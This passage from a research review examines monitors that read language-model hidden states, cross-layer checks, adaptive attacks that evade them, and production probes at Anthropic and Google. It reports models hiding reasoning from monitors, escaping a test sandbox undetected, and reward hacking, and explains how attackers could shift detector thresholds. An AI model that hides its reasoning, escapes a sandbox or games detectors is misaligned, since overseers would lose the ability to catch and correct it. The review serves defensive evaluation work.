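Tramèr doubts that this weakens the argument much. Researchers know of no way to use extra computing time to make image classifiers more robust. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of training data, and the construction doesn't require any more of it. For example, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. This reasoning is plausible, but it rests on the state of the field in 2021 and isn't a proof.

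Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the predicted factor of two. One certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255, and a separately designed certified detector had 37% against changes twice as large, up to 8/255.

The theorem has also helped researchers build a defence. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection with transduction, in which the defender adapts the model to the unlabelled test inputs before answering. The defence, guided by Tramèr's construction, reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result the paper cites. Unlike a monitor added to a fixed network, it changes the model with each batch of inputs.

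The theorem does not cover jailbreaks or prompt injections, because the attacker can write any text instead of making a small change to a harmless original. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study arbitrary inputs and limit how much computation each side can use. For classification, they prove that when one side has roughly the square of the other's resources, there is either a single attack that fools every weaker defender or a defence that withstands every weaker attacker.

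The proof relies on the fact that if two classifiers give an input different labels, at least one must be wrong. This doesn't carry over to generating text, where two different answers can both be right. The paper constructs a generative task that has neither such an attack nor such a defence when the gap in resources is somewhat smaller. On this task, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can do better than any fixed model. The task is artificial and depends on cryptographic assumptions, so it doesn't show that any existing monitor has this advantage.

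### What a credible test must contain

Testing on random inputs can't show that an attack is impossible. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker would search for one deliberately, so a credible test has to do so too.

Testing a consistency check starts with a threat model that states the attacker's goal, what the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows. Without one, no experiment could disprove the defender's claim. The testers then have to keep their attack within those limits. Because of a bug, the attack in the first evaluation of CrossMax exceeded its limits.

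The attacker also has to design the attack for the particular defence. By 2020, nearly all new defences were published with some kind of adaptive test, yet *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all 13 that it examined, using existing techniques and simpler attacks than those in the original papers. Many defenders had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it properly to their own.

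Another common fault was giving the attack an objective that didn't match evading the detector. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when any of five layer scores exceeds 3, but the tester's attack minimises their average. This objective gives a lower result for scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, which average 1 and trigger the alarm, than for five scores of 2, which average 2 and pass. Even a perfect search would then choose the input that gets caught, and the detector would look robust.

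Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying several search methods, including some that don't use gradients. They found that many detectors fail when the attacker makes an image's hidden state at some inner layer imitate that of a real image from another class. Papernot and McDaniel had tried this at the first layer. This attack is an especially relevant test for a cross-layer check, because only the layers before the imitated one can be relied on to show signs of manipulation.

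An evaluation should count the defence as beaten on an input if any of the attacks succeeds. If one attack beats the defence on 60 of 100 images, another on 50, and at least one of them on 85, the defence withstands both attacks on 15% of the images, not 40% or 50%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends this way of counting, and adds that a defender who changes the defence after a test must test it again with a new attack designed for the changed version. Carlini and Wagner ask for the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, results on more than one dataset, and public code. Evaluating a cross-layer check also requires running the same attack with the same budget against one layer and against all of them, to show what the extra layers contribute.

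Defences for language models need equally rigorous testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and none held up against strong adaptive attacks. In one comparison, human testers succeeded in every scenario while a static attack succeeded in none, so testing with an automated attack alone may not be enough. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that control what an agent may do. The protocol assumes that the attacker knows the defender's policy, and measures how many attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still completes, and how much the monitor slows it down. Those measures would also suit a monitor of hidden states.

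### What extra layers cost an attacker

The evidence supports a modest version of the original claim. Min and colleagues' all-layer detector was much harder to evade than its single-layer version, though one backdoor still evaded it most of the time. Adding layers helped much less in the CrossMax evaluation. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that attackers could evade monitors that read a language model's activations by optimising against them. On a harder task, writing database queries, they found that the model's accuracy fell as the evasion had to cover more layers.

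How much protection this gives depends on the burden it puts on the attacker. A larger change to an image matters only if someone would notice it, and the changes that defeated most of the CIFAR-10 detectors were invisible. More computing time is a weak obstacle when the attacker can prepare an attack offline and reuse it. A loss of accuracy is harder to make up for because it makes the model less useful to the attacker, but it protects best against misuse that requires difficult work. An attacker who wants only a short reply or a single forbidden action may lose very little.

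## What it would take to run these checks on frontier models

Developers mostly monitor frontier models, the most capable ones, by having another model read text. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a typical monitor is an AI agent that reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning that agent writes to plan them. Such a monitor doesn't have access to hidden states.

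### The decline of written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought now reveals less of what the model is doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's summary, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions, so the result shows that models can do it but not whether they tend to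 do it unprompted.

AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the many episodes in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

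OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links these changes to ordinary improvements in training. Models that predict text better can do more without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

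Hidden states are an obvious place to look, because a model has to compute its answer there whether or not it writes out the steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the decline makes it more urgent for Anthropic to improve and deploy monitors that read hidden states. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when agents cheat on the measure that scores their work, and uses probes to detect it in real time.

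This argument supports internal monitors in general, but it applies less clearly to cross-layer checks. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) flags unusual processing, so it could miss misbehavior on an ordinary prompt if the model processes that prompt in its usual way. Models that do more reasoning without writing it down may also produce more varied hidden states on hard but harmless tasks, which would make anomalies harder to detect.

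### Storage and computation

The amount of data a detector has to store depends on how it describes normal behaviour. Suppose a defender wants to compare each prompt with a million reference prompts, using a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. At two bytes per number and one token position per prompt, the hidden states take up

$$10^6\times 32\times 4{,}096\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 262\ \text{GB}.$$

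For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 dimensions, the total is 1.3 TB. Storing every position of 1,000-token prompts would multiply either figure by a thousand. LCF avoids this by keeping only a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension. At four bytes per number, these take about 1 MB for the smaller model, however many prompts the defender calibrates on.

Trained lenses fall in between. A full tuned lens for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 5.4 billion parameters if it reads the residual stream once per layer. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 smaller lenses on the same model, about six per layer, with roughly half a billion parameters in total. For a 405-billion-parameter model, full-size lenses at about six per layer would need more than 200 billion parameters.

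Running the lenses can be even more demanding than storing them. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so turning one hidden state of the 70B model into a full prediction takes about 2 billion arithmetic operations. Doing this at all 80 layers takes about 170 billion operations per token, more than the roughly 140 billion the model itself uses. A monitor that tracks only a few possible answers can skip nearly all of this work.

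Probes take very little compute to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 dimensions needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many. LCF also takes very little compute. For these methods, false alarms are a much bigger obstacle than computation.

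### False alarms when attacks are rare

If a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, and a detector has a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 100 prompts in a million are attacks. A detector with a false positive rate of 15%, about LCF's rate in its backdoor tests, raises about 150,000 false alarms. Even if it catches every attack, only about one alarm in 1,500 is real. Nobody could review that many alarms by hand, and blocking every flagged prompt would make the service unusable.

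A developer can instead run a check that needs little compute on every prompt, then run a more compute-intensive check only on the prompts that the first one flags. In the table, we assume that the first check catches all 100 attacks and that the second catches 90% of those it receives.

| False positive rate of first check | False positive rate of second check | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
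|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No second check | 150,000 | 100 | 0.07% |
| 1% | No second check | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 15% | 1% | 1,500 | 90 | 6% |
| 15% | 0.1% | 150 | 90 | 38% |

The second check runs on only 15% of the traffic, so it uses 15% of the compute that checking all of it would take. It can therefore use methods that are too slow to run on every prompt.

The second check's false positive rate has to be measured on harmless prompts that the first check flagged. These prompts are likely to be unusual, and may also be harder for the second check to classify correctly. If its false positive rate on them is 5% instead of 1%, the false alarms in the third row rise from 1,500 to 7,500.

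Misses at the two stages also add up. If the first check catches 80% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 72%. The defender therefore has to set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage.

### Monitors already in service

Anthropic uses a two-stage system of this kind to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a linear probe scores the conversation at every token while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, a fine-tuned language model, also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with roughly equal weights.

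The probe's default design pools evidence from all the layers without testing whether they agree. On about 7,000 conversations from human attackers, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more. These attacks were static, so the result doesn't show how much harder adaptive attacks become when the probe reads more layers.

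In December 2025, Anthropic ran the full system in the background on live traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or 500 requests per million. If 100 requests per million were attacks and the system caught them all, 100 of those 500 refusals would be justified. Anthropic doesn't report the real number of attacks, so we know only that the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

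The system needs 3.5% of the extra computation that Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers needed. The original version of those classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If the version in this comparison added about the same amount, the new system adds less than 1%.

Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, but none that worked on all eight. An earlier two-stage system without the probe had five such failures in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 failures, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

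Google DeepMind's monitor uses even less of the network. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a single layer in the middle of the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A one-layer probe can't test whether layers agree, and the researchers list as a limitation that they didn't compare their probes with all-layer probes. Google has since deployed probes informed by their findings.

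The table compares a simple probe that averages its score over all tokens, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The rates come from test sets that were deliberately different from the training data.

| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
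| Questions about cybersecurity | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about cybersecurity | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that build up over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

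When choosing the threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. That helps explain why the selected probe has a low false positive rate on coding prompts but misses many attacks. They also say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that accepts low-scoring prompts, flags high-scoring ones and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash also gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large.

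Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), give a more detailed reading of hidden states. One copy of the model describes a hidden state in words, and another reconstructs the hidden state from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A 100-token description takes about as much computation as 100 tokens of the model's own output, so the method suits a second stage of checking better than a first.

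Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate hidden states into text, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published which layers these monitors read, what they cost to run, how often they're wrong, or whether they compare layers.

### Long inputs and agents with many steps

Google's results show that a detector can fail badly on longer inputs. The harmless long prompts in its tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If a prompt of that length contains 50 harmful tokens that score 8 each and the rest score −1, the average over the whole prompt is almost −1. The probe Google selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which in this example is 8.

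Taking the maximum score risks false alarms, because a longer text offers more chances for a high score. One probe that used the highest scores anywhere in the text missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, cutting one probe's misses on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%. But it made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the hidden states from even a single layer didn't fit in the processors' memory. Storing every layer's hidden states for one million-token prompt takes 262 GB in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, as much as the whole reference library above.

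LCF avoids this problem by reading only the prompt's last token. For an agent, the monitor has to run again whenever new material arrives, because a web page opened on step 50 may contain an injected instruction. False alarms then accumulate over steps just as they do over layers. If they are independent and the false positive rate is 15% per step, a harmless 20-step task has a 96% chance of raising an alarm. Even at a rate of 0.05%, a harmless 200-step task has about a 10% chance. False alarms on the same task probably cluster, which would lower these figures, but a developer who wants to interrupt at most 1% of 200-step tasks may need a rate of about 0.005% per step.

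Anthropic's probe reduces this problem by smoothing its scores with a moving average, so one odd token rarely triggers an alarm. This requires storing only one number between tokens, and a cross-layer score could use the same method. Smoothing doesn't help against an attack spread over many steps that each look normal. Google's selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over a conversation.

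### Calibration when use keeps changing

Min and colleagues assume that LCF's 200 calibration prompts come from the same kind of traffic that the model will receive. A public chatbot receives many kinds of traffic at once, and the mix changes. Suppose 90% of prompts are in English, with a false positive rate of 1%, and 10% are in other languages, with a rate of 20%. The prompts that aren't in English would then produce 69% of the false alarms, even though the overall rate of 2.9% may look tolerable.

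Separate thresholds for each language and task would fix this but would require much more data. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value, a developer needs around 25,000 harmless prompts, which produce about 25 false alarms, give or take five. With 20 languages and ten kinds of task, that comes to 5 million prompts. Attackers could also look for the combination of language and task with the loosest threshold.

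If the developer recalibrates automatically on recent traffic, attackers can influence the threshold. Suppose the developer always sets it to flag the top 1% of scores, and an attacker sends enough high-scoring prompts to make up the top 2%. The threshold then falls among the attacker's prompts, and half of them pass. The developer therefore has to calibrate on traffic that someone has vetted.

Updating the model changes its hidden states, so the developer has to calibrate again even if the traffic stays the same. With 1,000-token prompts and a 70-billion-parameter model, processing 200 calibration prompts takes a little over a minute on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Rebuilding a library of a million reference prompts on the same processor takes about 100 hours. The developer also has to retrain probes on labelled examples, and an attack that failed against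 the old version may work against the new one.

### Access and the largest public tests

Customers of a closed model can't read its hidden states, so the developer or the company hosting the model has to run the check. Large models often have their layers spread over several machines, but this is a small obstacle for a method like LCF, because each machine can compute the scores for its own layers and pass on one number per layer.

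Outside researchers can test cross-layer checks only on models whose parameters they can download, unless a developer gives them special access. The largest model used in a public test of a true cross-layer check appears to be the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Pettyjohn and colleagues used its layer-by-layer predictions to detect one kind of injected instruction in multiple-choice tasks. Min and colleagues tested LCF on Qwen2.5-14B, which appears to be the largest model used in a public test of a check that covers several threats and doesn't need a list of possible answers.

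Researchers have applied related tools to larger models but have not tested them for detection. Chen and colleagues measured how many layers predictions take to settle in the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS to study reasoning effort. Pettyjohn and colleagues ran eight training steps for their lenses on a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, enough to show that existing hardware can handle the training. Anthropic's all-layer probe uses the hidden states that a score like LCF's would need, but no frontier developer appears to have published a test of whether measuring agreement between layers would improve such a probe.
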